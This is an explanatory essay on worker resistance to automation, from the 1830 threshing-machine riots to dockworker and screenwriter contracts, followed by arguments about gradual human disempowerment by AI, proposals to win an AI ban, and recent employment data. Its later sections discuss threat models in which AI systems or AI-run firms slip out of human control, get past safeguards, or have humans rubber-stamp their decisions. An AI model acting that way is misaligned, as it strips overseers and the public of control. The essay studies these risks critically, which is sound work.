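English farm labourers used to spend much of the winter threshing, beating grain out of its husks with a hand tool called a flail. This work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine let one worker do what had taken five. From August 1830, labourers across southern and eastern England destroyed the machines and demanded higher wages and more generous poor relief. They also sent threatening letters, many signed "Swing", the name of an imaginary captain.

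Bad harvests and news of revolution in France also stirred up unrest, so it isn't obvious how much the machines mattered. To measure their effect, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for the words "threshing machine" and found 549 advertisements that showed where farmers used the machines. They added machines recorded in farming surveys of the time, then compared the machines' locations with those of more than 3,000 incidents in the riots of 1830 to 1832. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of those without.

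That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble and because most machines did not appear in the newspapers. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspaper advertisements mentioned a threshing machine in only 36 of them.

Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by their soil. Early machines were only worth using for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. So parishes with a lot of clay tended to have fewer machines, for reasons unrelated to their labourers' mood. These parishes had fewer riots from 1830 to 1832, although they had been no calmer in earlier decades.

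By the soil method, each additional machine led to more than six additional riots. In the simple comparison, adjusted for other differences between parishes, each additional machine was associated with fewer than 0.4. Caprettini and Voth attribute the gap to flaws in the simple comparison, including the missing machines and farmers' reluctance to buy machines where they expected trouble. But the gap is so wide that the exact number is not very reliable. The soil method would also exaggerate the effect if wheat-growing parishes had another grievance in 1830 that the clay parishes lacked. Still, both methods suggest that the machines made riots more likely.

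Labourers with other ways to earn a living rioted less. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns as in those further away. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. These comparisons rest on the simpler method, so Caprettini and Voth treat them as suggestive.

The riots won higher wages in many places, but not for long. On 4 December 1830, road workers from West Chiltington in Sussex were already marching to the magistrates to complain that their parish had broken its promise. The effect on machines lasted much longer. Griffin finds that in many districts they did not return to general use until the start of the 1840s. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), an earlier version of the soil study, reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed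 for decades in areas with riots, but the published version omits this result.

The labourers suffered heavily for that delay. Griffin gives totals of 19 executions, 644 prison sentences and 505 people transported to what is now Tasmania.

Farm labourers, who had no union, held back machines for longer than the skilled croppers of Yorkshire, partly because many farmers did not much want the machines. An official in Hindon, Wiltshire, reported that farmers were putting their machines outside for the crowds to destroy. The machines often saved farmers little money, since a farmer who dismissed his threshers might then have to help support them through the local poor rate. But a Yorkshire mill owner who gave up his shearing frames would lose business to rivals.

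### Dockworkers who sold their consent

The union of dockworkers on the West Coast of the United States, led by Harry Bridges, had long used work rules to limit how far employers could save labour. By 1960, it had decided that employers would bring in machines anyway and that it should demand payment for allowing them. Under that year's Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, employers could bring in machines and drop many of the old rules. In return, they promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers because of the machines, and paid about $29 million over five and a half years to fund early retirement and a guaranteed minimum income.

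The two sides renewed the deal in 1966. But shipping containers cut the need for labour faster than the union had expected, and in 1971 its members began a strike that lasted more than four months. The deal served older registered workers well but did less for casual workers, whom the guarantee left out, and it put no permanent limit on machines.

By January 2025, the only fully autonomous cranes at American ports were on the West Coast, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. At one terminal in Long Beach, driverless trucks and cranes have replaced human operators entirely. When West Coast dockworkers negotiated a new contract in 2023, they won a rule on how many mechanics automated terminals must have, but S&P Global reported that they had little success making up for past concessions on automation.

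On the East Coast, a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association, had also negotiated a payment in 1960. Shippers still pay its members a "container royalty" on each ton of cargo to make up for the work that containers eliminated. In 2024 the union went much further and declared, according to The Maritime Executive, that it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation at any port.

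A three-day strike that October won dockworkers a 62% pay rise over six years, which would raise the top hourly wage from $39 to $63, but it did not settle the dispute over automation. Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract* describes how talks then stalled over semi-automated equipment, and how President-elect Donald Trump publicly sided with the union.

The January 2025 deal fell well short of the union's demand. It kept a ban from earlier contracts on equipment that works without any human involvement. Employers can install more semi-automated cranes, but they must add one job for each crane, including those already in place. The two sides have to agree on any new technology, and an arbitrator decides if they can't. According to Labor Notes, the cranes will still need less labour than ordinary ones, and the new jobs in New Jersey will be in maintenance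 instead of operating cranes. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it already has.

Nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract, which runs until 30 September 2030, according to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025). The dockworkers won a six-year limit on full automation and a share of the gains from semi-automation. They will have to defend both in 2030, when the machines will probably be better and cheaper.

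### Hollywood writers and AI

Screenwriters were among the first workers to strike partly over generative AI. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America stopped work for nearly five months, and 99% of voting members approved the contract that followed (Michigan Public, 2023). Under the contract, studios may not credit AI as a writer, use its drafts to reduce a human writer's credit and pay, or force writers to use it. Studios must also tell writers when material they give them came from AI.

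These rules protect writers who get hired but do not guarantee that studios will hire as many of them. A studio that makes half as many shows can follow every rule while half the writers lose their work. The contract also set minimum numbers of writers for many series, which protects jobs more directly, but only on shows that studios decide to make.

The contract expired in 2026. This time the two sides reached a deal within weeks, without a strike, Fortune (2026) reported. The new contract keeps the 2023 protections and requires studios to give the guild written notice if they license writers' work to train generative AI. The guild can then ask to discuss payment, according to Screen Daily. But the studios did not agree to pay, and they remain free to license the work, according to Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026). The writers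 also kept the staffing minimums, which the studios had wanted to relax.

The Writers Guild of America's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026) reports that 90% of voters approved the contract, which runs until May 2030. The guild's West Coast president said it negotiated while the industry was shrinking and healthcare costs were rising fast. That may explain why the guild settled for so little on AI, since studios with less work to offer have less to fear from a strike.

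The writers have kept their main protections for a full contract and into the next. They did better than the Nottinghamshire knitters partly because the major studios negotiate as a group, so no big studio can undercut the others by ignoring the contract. However, films made by AI outside the studio system might undercut all the major studios.

### Laws that require a human

A law can go further than a contract because it also binds employers without unions and firms that don't exist yet. Illinois passed two of the clearest examples in 2025. One bars community colleges from using AI in place of a teacher, and the other bars companies from offering therapy by AI, though teachers and therapists may still use it to help with their work. The therapy law can stop a clinic from replacing its therapists with AI, but it is hard to apply when people tell a general-purpose chatbot about their problems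 instead of seeing a therapist.

Drivers have been less successful. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills that would have required a trained person in heavy self-driving trucks. The Teamsters union backed the bills, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them. No federal law reserves driving for people, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

Such a law can last a long time when it costs each customer little. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, which keeps attendants in work at every filling station in the state. Oregon adopted a similar ban in 1951 and largely dropped it in 2023. If an attendant costs $20 an hour and serves 20 cars in that time, each driver pays about a dollar extra. A human driver would add hundreds of dollars to the cost of a long truck journey, so freight companies have a much stronger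 reason to fight a law that requires one.

### Delays, shares and lasting limits

| Who resisted | What they demanded | What they won | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottinghamshire knitters, 1811 | Old piece rates and no cut-ups | Old piece rates | One summer |
| Yorkshire croppers, 1812 | No shearing frames | Many frames out of action | No lasting gain |
| Farm labourers, 1830 | No threshing machines, higher wages | Both, in many places | About ten years for machines in many districts, much less for wages |
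| West Coast dockworkers, 1960 | Payment for accepting machines | Job guarantees and early retirement | Renewed in 1966, but with no lasting limit on machines |
| East Coast dockworkers, 2024–25 | No automation or semi-automation | No full automation, one job per semi-automated crane | Until September 2030, unless renewed |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Limits on AI | Protection of credit and pay | Renewed until May 2030 |

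Workers delay the use of a machine when they make it dangerous or troublesome to own. The machine would still save money, so owners try again once the danger has passed. The delay can still be worth a lot. Ten years without threshing machines might have covered most of the remaining working life of a labourer of 50, but they helped a labourer of 20 only if he used the time to find other work.

Workers can get a share of the gains from machines when they accept them in exchange for concessions. This works best for people who already have the job, since a guarantee against layoffs can protect them until they retire. Employers don't have to offer the next generation the same terms, and they need fewer workers from it.

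A lasting limit is much harder to win because it needs a rule that binds every competitor, work that can't easily move elsewhere, and a machine that would save employers too little to be worth fighting for. New Jersey's petrol law nearly meets all three conditions. The croppers had no such rule, and shearing frames saved mill owners a great deal. Ports are in between. One contract covers about 35 ports from Maine to the Gulf Coast, and a port can't move to another country, but the savings from automation grow as wages rise and machines improve.

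By the same test, freelance translators have little chance of keeping AI out. Their clients can hire anyone in the world, no contract covers the whole trade, and the software is extremely cheap. Doctors are in a stronger position, because licensing laws already bind every hospital. But the more patients could save by using AI, the more pressure legislators would face to change those laws.

Strikes and contracts also depend on employers needing workers, and employers may need them less as AI improves. Some campaigners hope labour unrest could help win a ban on advanced AI, but nobody in these disputes won anything nearly so broad.

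### Were the resisters wrong?

The usual verdict on the Luddites is that they were wrong about the long-run effects of machines. William Cobbett, a radical journalist who sympathised with the poor, told them so in 1816. He argued that money saved on wages in one trade would pay for wages in another, so output would grow and people would find other work. Britain did become far richer, and the descendants of the machine-breakers live much better than they did. But by 1831 Cobbett had turned against threshing machines, because he saw no sense in putting men out of work and then feeding them badly for doing something useless.

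The gains took a long time to reach workers. The biggest improvements in British workers' living standards came between the 1860s and the 1890s, and a cropper who was 25 in 1812 would have been 73 in 1860. Many hand workers got poorer in the meantime. Weavers in Bolton earned about 33 shillings a week in 1795, 14 in 1815 and less than 6 around 1830. Machines were only one cause. Too many people had taken up weaving, and pay fell sharply before power looms were common, but the looms ended any hope that it would recover.

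The knitters and croppers expected to lose their income and standing, and many of them did. Most resisters were not predicting how machines would affect workers over the next century. Hobsbawm notes that David Ricardo, a leading economist of the time, thought workers' hostility to machines was well founded.

Their children's prospects are harder to trace, but a later case gives some idea. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied American cities that replaced telephone operators with automatic dialling between the world wars. The next generation of young women was about as likely to have a job as the one before, because offices and restaurants hired more of them. However, the operators who had lost their jobs were more likely to end up in worse-paid work or to stop working.

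The children of displaced workers may do worse than their peers. Philip Oreopoulos, Marianne Page and Ann Huff Stevens found that Canadian men whose fathers lost their jobs when a firm closed earned about 9% less as adults than the sons of similar men who kept their jobs. Firms close for many reasons besides automation, but a family that loses its income has less to spend on its children whatever the cause.

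None of this means Britain should have banned the machines. Cheap cloth helped millions of poor families, who far outnumbered the croppers, and a permanent ban would have made the croppers' own children poorer too. But the record does suggest that the resisters were not simply mistaken. They were asked to give up their livelihoods for benefits that would mostly go to others, and nobody offered them anything like the pensions and guaranteed pay that West Coast dockworkers got in 1960.

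## The case for resisting in order to keep humanity in charge

The machine-breakers wanted to save their own livelihoods. Some people who study the dangers of AI worry instead that humanity as a whole could lose its say over the future, even if automation made everyone rich. They see this as an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or to its chance of ever having a good future. In their scenario, companies and governments keep choosing machines because machines do the job better, until hardly anything depends on people. This differs from the best-known scenarios of existential risk from AI, in which an AI escapes from its makers and attacks.

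### When people have nothing left to trade

Humanity has leverage over the economy, much as strikers have over an employer, because little gets made or sold for long without people. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, the computer scientists Critch and Krueger (2020) describe how that leverage could disappear, a risk they call "economic displacement of humans".

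Critch and Krueger's scenario starts with autonomous corporations, companies that AI runs by itself. Idealists might set up the first ones to make finance or manufacturing more efficient. If these companies outcompeted human-run ones, they could spread to mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply one another with raw materials. Critch and Krueger think many people would find such an economy bleak, but they count it as a threat to human survival only once some group of these companies can keep going and grow without people. Critch and Krueger call such an economy "prepotent", which roughly means that it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people couldn't stop it.

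Suppose a mining company employs the people of a nearby town. The company has a selfish reason to keep the town's river clean, because sick miners dig less. Once robots dig the ore and other machines buy it, a poisoned river costs the company nothing. The townspeople might still have something to sell, as comparative advantage suggests, but the company would lose little if they stopped selling it.

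People also need clean air, clean water and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines don't. Critch and Krueger therefore expect a machine economy's waste and resource use to endanger people by default, unless the leading companies chose to protect people for reasons unrelated to what they produce. No single company or government would have decided to create this economy, so nobody in particular would be responsible for making it safe. Critch and Krueger wrote to show AI researchers what to guard against, and they don't claim that any of this will happen.

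### Why institutions look after people

The mining company might still have human shareholders, and the town might have a government that could fine it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose authors include Krueger, argue that these protections would weaken too. They make six claims:

1. The economy, culture and the state mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
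2. People keep these systems useful partly on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As machines replace people, both kinds of influence shrink.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can cause losses in the others.
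6. Together, these losses could leave people unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to stay alive.

The second claim matters most, and it is easy to overlook because no economy has ever run without people. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and can afford it because an employer wants the customer's work. None of them has to care about the customer. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and pay for work about 60%, so most economic activity starts or ends with a person, but far less of it would if wages disappeared.

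Firms would find it hard to hold back from automating. They can copy an AI worker almost at once but need years to train a human one, and they pay payroll taxes and minimum wages only for humans. Expecting automation can also speed it up. If a hospital expects software to read its scans in ten years, it trains fewer radiologists now, and students choose other careers. The resulting shortage gives the hospital another reason to buy the software.

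Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. They point to countries that rely on oil money, where governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might be in the same position. Human soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which limits what even a dictator can order. People disagree about how well votes and property rights would protect citizens whom the government no longer needed.

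Kulveit and colleagues compare the ideas in a culture to living things that spread from person to person. A cult that tells its followers to starve doesn't last long, because they die. Harmful ideas have often spread widely, but they have always needed living people to carry them, which limits the harm. AI systems can write, repeat and respond to ideas by themselves, so that limit would no longer apply.

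Kulveit and colleagues see an early hint of this in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. People posted its conversations online, and later models were trained on them. Other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The example is weak because little harm came of it and people did most of the spreading.

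### Can one institution rescue another?

If the economy stopped serving people, a democratic government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on the government for their living just when it stopped depending on them for taxes. AI companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising to influence the law and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

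This is a serious objection to accommodation, because nearly every plan for sharing the proceeds of automation relies on the state. But governments can also influence companies. A government that still answers to voters could break up an AI company or limit its lobbying before the company became too powerful. Kulveit and colleagues show how a decline could reinforce itself, but they don't show that it would start faster than people could respond.

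### Rich without influence, or too poor to live

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish **relative disempowerment**, in which people stay rich or get richer but lose influence, from **absolute disempowerment**, in which they can't meet their basic needs or keep their basic freedoms.

People could lose influence without getting poorer. Suppose they receive all of the world's income today. Their income then grows by 3% a year while the whole economy grows by 10%, and AI systems control the rest of the income. After 50 years, people's income is more than four times as high, but it makes up less than 4% of the world's total.

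| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well, but AI systems make most of the decisions about what to build and buy | People can't afford necessities, partly because AI companies outbid them for land and energy |
| Culture | Human art thrives but has little influence on the wider culture | Machines produce a culture that people can't follow, or one that turns them against their own interests |
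| State | Public services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to write and interpret the law | The state treats its citizens as a nuisance and governs them by rules they can't understand |

Whether the middle column describes a catastrophe depends partly on values. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an enormous loss even if living standards never fell, because humanity could no longer direct the world's resources towards its own goals. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, defines existential risk more narrowly, leaving out futures in which AI holds political power but lets people run their own lives. Many people have little political influence now and still live well, so the narrower definition is reasonable. The stronger reason to fear relative disempowerment is that people without influence could do little to stop it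 from becoming absolute.

Disempowerment may also happen faster than the word "gradual" suggests. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites an estimate of five to ten years and thinks humanity could pass the point of no return even sooner. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand over the Earth to AGI and die out as a result, most likely beginning in the 2030s. His figure is one person's judgement, and is better evidence of his concern than of the actual probability.

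David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, has since looked for precedents. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he compares humanity to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Another precedent is kings, who once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

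These comparisons support the idea that owning nearly everything at the start doesn't guarantee influence later. They are weaker as warnings of a quiet decline, because English kings gave up much of their power under the threat of violence. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne to an invasion in 1688. Aristocrats also lost influence to other human beings, whose interests mattered as much as their own, and many aristocrats went on living very comfortably.

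### How people might keep their influence

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues first want researchers to measure how much influence people are losing. They don't call for a ban on AI. They suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much popular culture it produces, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. They would also record AI's share of the economy separately from the shares that go to labour and capital.

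Governments could limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI systems' ownership of property, and taxing the revenue AI generates. They could also strengthen people's influence by speeding up democratic procedures and giving citizens "AI delegates", which would argue for a person's interests as fast as other machines operate. Kulveit and colleagues also want research on how to keep a whole society of people and machines serving human interests.

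Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that firms have a reason to get around limits on AI, since these usually mean giving up some of what AI could produce. They also acknowledge that countries that hold back could lose ground to countries that don't. They expect most limits to buy time at best, and they write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

Mowshowitz is even more pessimistic. He argues that if a law required a human decision-maker, an AI system could find someone to approve whatever it had decided, and a company could replace any overseer who kept slowing things down. He also asks why people who think the world can't agree to pause AI development expect it to control how everyone uses AI afterwards, which would be harder. This is a good argument for resisting early, because a handful of companies build the most capable models, while millions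 of firms may use them.

Wiblin's interview with Duvenaud covers two practical follow-up projects. The first is a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much agency people lose over time. It would be useful to both sides, since nobody can yet say whether the process has begun. The second is Workshop Labs, a project to have people create and own digital "clones" of their expertise. A good accountant could then earn money from her clone instead of losing her job to somebody else's. But thousands of other accountants could do the same, and competition would drive down what each clone earns, as with Hanson's ems.

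### Would loyal AI systems protect people?

Critics of the argument mostly accept that AI could do the work, but they doubt that people would lose control of it. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), expects many competing AI systems with plenty of human owners, because people can already copy advanced models cheaply. He points out that a society could overpower any individual by uniting against them, but societies almost never do this except to extreme criminals. He sees no reason to expect AI systems in China and America to join forces against humans.

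Mowshowitz replies that the argument never relied on AI systems working together. Competition alone would push each firm to hand its decisions to AI, because its rivals were doing so. He is right about that, but Cowen's point about ownership still holds, because owners could give up the day-to-day decisions and keep the profits.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes this defence further. It agrees that culture would lose an important constraint once the economy no longer needed human labour. But it argues that gradual disempowerment is convincing only if AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they don't do what their developers or users want, or if a few people use AI to take power from everyone else. Powerful people generally want to stay powerful, so shareholders with a loyal AI adviser would have every reason to ask whether a proposed change would make them lose control of their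 company. If it would, they could vote against it.

Kulveit replies that a loyal AI has to be loyal to someone or something. A government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution. Prime ministers already spend much of their time doing what the office requires, and they might end up approving whatever the AI recommended. If the AI instead obeyed the prime minister personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship.

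Competition also makes it harder to keep people in charge. Suppose two companies have equally loyal AI systems. One company's owners ask for the fastest possible growth. The other's also ask for fast growth, but insist that people approve every major decision. The first company acts sooner and takes the second one's customers. An honest adviser could warn the slower company's owners about the long-term danger to humanity, but would also have to tell them that holding back alone would ruin them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe the same trap.

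But it isn't obvious that the faster company's owners have lost anything important. Shareholders rarely run companies today. They would be disempowered only if they couldn't take back control, for example because the AI ignored them or the courts stopped enforcing their rights. Loyal AI would therefore protect owners fairly well as long as the law did. It would do much less for people who own nothing, since an AI adviser can't vote with shares its user doesn't have. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* would call that a concentration of power and treat it as a different problem, but the people left out would still have lost their influence.

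People could also ask a loyal and very capable AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment. Mowshowitz thinks this might work, but he doesn't want to depend on it, because people may take steps they can't reverse before such an AI exists.

### Using an accident to win a ban

People who want to stop AI before it can replace humanity need to persuade the rest of the world. Gradual disempowerment makes this hard because it might never produce an obvious emergency. In a December 2025 reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues discuss a version of this problem that the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh raised. If the danger builds up slowly, no single new model adds much to it, so a rule against taking serious risks might never clearly apply.

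In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways in which humanity could survive. Extremely powerful AI might turn out to be too hard to build, or humanity might ban it. If someone does build it, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might be able to detect and disable any system that tries. Disaster happens only if all four fail. In one of their examples, the chances of success are 5% for technical barriers, 30% for a ban, 20% for harmless goals and 10% for detection, each assuming that the previous ones have failed. The chance of disaster is then

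0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 48%

Raising the chance of a ban from 30% to 60% would lower the result to about 27%. The inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows how much a ban could matter to someone who doubts the other three.

Cappelen and colleagues see several obstacles to banning AI. People don't agree that it threatens humanity, governments and companies have a lot to gain from it, and anyone who stops alone lets the others get ahead. It is also unclear how anyone would enforce a ban and what it would cover. It could apply only to systems more powerful than today's, which would leave a fuzzy line, to all machine learning, or, in the most radical version, even to programming languages.

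Public debate might lead to a ban, as it helped to end slavery, and AI systems might even persuade people to adopt one. But Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are among the most plausible routes to one. An accident large enough to frighten people could convince them of the danger and give governments an occasion to act together. Very large accidents are less likely, though, and the largest might leave nobody to learn from them. AI would also have to be the clear cause, and the problem would have to have no easy fix.

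Accidents have held back some technologies but not others. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and Three Mile Island made it much harder to build nuclear reactors in the United States even though it injured nobody. Cars kill more than a million people a year, yet people keep buying bigger ones. Cappelen and colleagues want a ban that would last for thousands of years, and they admit that no accident has influenced a technology for nearly that long.

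They argue that preventing accidents could make humanity less safe. They imagine a safety system in 2030 stopping an AI that would have destroyed a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans more powerful AI, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same safeguards and destroys humanity. They recommend "accident leveraging", which means campaigners should be ready to turn an accident, or a near miss, into a ban. They don't conclude that people should let every accident happen, since the harm is real and any one accident might not lead to a ban.

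In their reply to critics, they insist that this doesn't mean causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally important sense. But they also suggest that supporters may have reason to prefer liability rules, which make companies pay for damage afterwards, over licences that require models to be checked before release, partly because liability rules prevent fewer accidents. Anyone who chose weaker safety rules for that reason would bear some responsibility for the resulting injuries.

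### Turning anger over lost jobs into a ban

In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) doubt that an accident will give people a useful warning about AI. Developers could dismiss a small one as a glitch, and a truly dangerous AI might behave well until it was too strong to stop. Mass unemployment would be harder to explain away. Sterri and Skjelbred would use the anger it causes to win an international ban on research into more powerful AI, or at least a pause long enough to make such AI safe.

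Some who argue for resistance expect rapid automation to put people out of work faster than they can retrain. Some workers would not try to retrain, because AI might take the next job before they were ready for it. Unions would demand a halt to AI development, and small businesses and employers' organisations might join them if AI threatened their finances. These groups have far more members than the AI safety movement and could press governments in many countries at once. Most of them would be trying to protect jobs, but a freeze on AI would also reduce the existential risk.

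The strategy depends on job losses coming quickly. If they come slowly, people find new work, governments calm the rest with small concessions, and those who lose out blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that campaigners might support faster automation in the short run and oppose policies that slow it or soften its effects, such as labour protections, taxes on AI and basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain", they write. The threshing-machine riots fit this reasoning, because labourers with other ways to earn a living rioted less.

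Sterri and Skjelbred concede that the strategy is "ethically dubious", but defend it by saying that people generally accept a firm's right to replace workers with machines if it gives the workers proper notice, because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. They think letting automation harm workers is morally better than exploiting accidents, which they see as closer to terrorism.

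This defence doesn't fit the plan well. The long-run benefits of automation are supposed to justify the harm to workers, but the plan is to stop AI before many of those benefits arrive. The plan also depends on displaced workers suffering, which is not something a firm wants when it replaces a clerk.

The plan also has a practical problem, because people who have encouraged automation would make poor leaders for the workers it harms. Sterri and Skjelbred imagine one part of the AI safety movement speeding up automation while another organises the workers, but they wonder whether this could succeed if the public found out.

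They also accept that mass unemployment could increase other dangers:

- **Misuse:** more people with technical skills might be willing to use AI to commit atrocities.
- **Authoritarian backlash:** angry voters might turn to leaders who would refuse to cooperate on an international ban.
- **Conflict:** instability could make nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely.

Slowing automation down would seem safer, but Sterri and Skjelbred argue that few people will support this before they feel threatened. They add that research would continue during a ban on using AI. When the ban eventually ended, companies would release much more powerful systems all at once, with greater risks and more sudden job losses. This is a fair objection to banning only the use of AI. It doesn't apply to campaigning for a ban on research now while also helping people who lose their jobs, though such a campaign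 might attract less support.

### Would the backlash come in time?

AI could become dangerous long before enough people lose their jobs to it. A company can build a powerful model in a laboratory, while a bank or hospital may take years to reorganise its work around one. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that AI development is so expensive that investors will want profits along the way. Companies therefore have to sell each generation of models before they can pay for the next, which should cause widespread automation before any model can threaten humanity.

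This is plausible but far from certain, because investors can fund the next model just because they expect profits later. The evidence so far favours this objection. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold between October 2025 and mid-2026, while total employment barely changed. A developer might also recover the cost of a model by using it for research, without replacing many workers elsewhere.

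Cappelen and colleagues have further doubts about the strategy. They know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation across a whole field, and say it usually only causes delays. The closest exception they mention is New Jersey's petrol law. They also point out that unrest tends to have little effect on policy abroad. Unemployed Americans have little influence over Chinese policy, and any country that refused to join a ban could expect its economy to grow faster than those of the countries that joined. Faster automation could make people angrier, but it could also make a ban less likely, because AI becomes harder to remove as an economy relies on it more. They don't know which effect would be stronger.

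A successful campaign might also stop research on making AI safe. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that workers could come to see all AI research as a threat to their jobs. They hope that unions would learn to distinguish safety research from other AI research, so that safety work could continue until it was safe to lift the ban.

Workers lose leverage as AI replaces them, which makes the timing even harder. If AI had replaced 5% of a country's workers, the other 95% could support them with a general strike that no government could ignore. If it had replaced 60%, many more people would be angry, but a strike by the remaining workers would do far less damage, and machines could probably take over much of their work too. Sterri and Skjelbred's plan needs job losses to become severe enough to unite workers across borders while governments and employers still depend on their labor.

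## Will people still be able to live on wages?

Sterri and Skjelbred's plan depends on mass unemployment, but employment and pay have held up so far. The clearest change is that young people find it harder to get a first job in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Today's data can't show what wages would be once machines could do everything, so economists use models, and their results differ.

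### Fewer first jobs

The most detailed figures come from ADP, an American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They rank occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks, then compare the most exposed two fifths with the rest.

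Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the less exposed occupations it rose by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%.

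The job losses came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or be dismissed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it to help with their own work.

In France, too, permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist the work, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively have about the same total employment as other firms.

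Statistics Canada is more sceptical that AI is reducing employment. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports the agency's November finding that young people may be struggling to find work, but not necessarily because of AI. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI.

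None of this has shown up in wages yet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted the number of jobs rather than base pay. Researchers at the European Central Bank found no significant link between an American occupation's risk of replacement by AI and its wage growth since 2019. These findings are less reassuring than they sound because wage data leave out people who never get hired.

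### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Jobs exposed to AI also differ from other jobs in unrelated ways. For example, they employ more graduates, so a slump in graduate hiring would look much like an AI effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap shrinks to 9 points after adjusting for how many graduates each occupation employs, and to 8 points after also adjusting for interest rates and remote work. That remaining gap is too small to distinguish from chance in their data.

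Adjusting for education may hide part of the effect, though. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, recent graduates are the people it would replace.

Timing is another problem, because exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that it is a mistake to blame AI for the American pattern. The Bank of Canada finds that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations has risen since 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The main reason is that unemployed people take longer to find work in them. In the earlier Canadian study, Mehdi and Frenette couldn't separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population changes and the trade dispute with the United States.

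Remote work makes the French figures harder to interpret. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations and notes that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate. A firm that cut back on remote staff for other reasons would therefore appear to be replacing them with AI. In the American data, however, controlling for remote work alone shrinks the gap only slightly.

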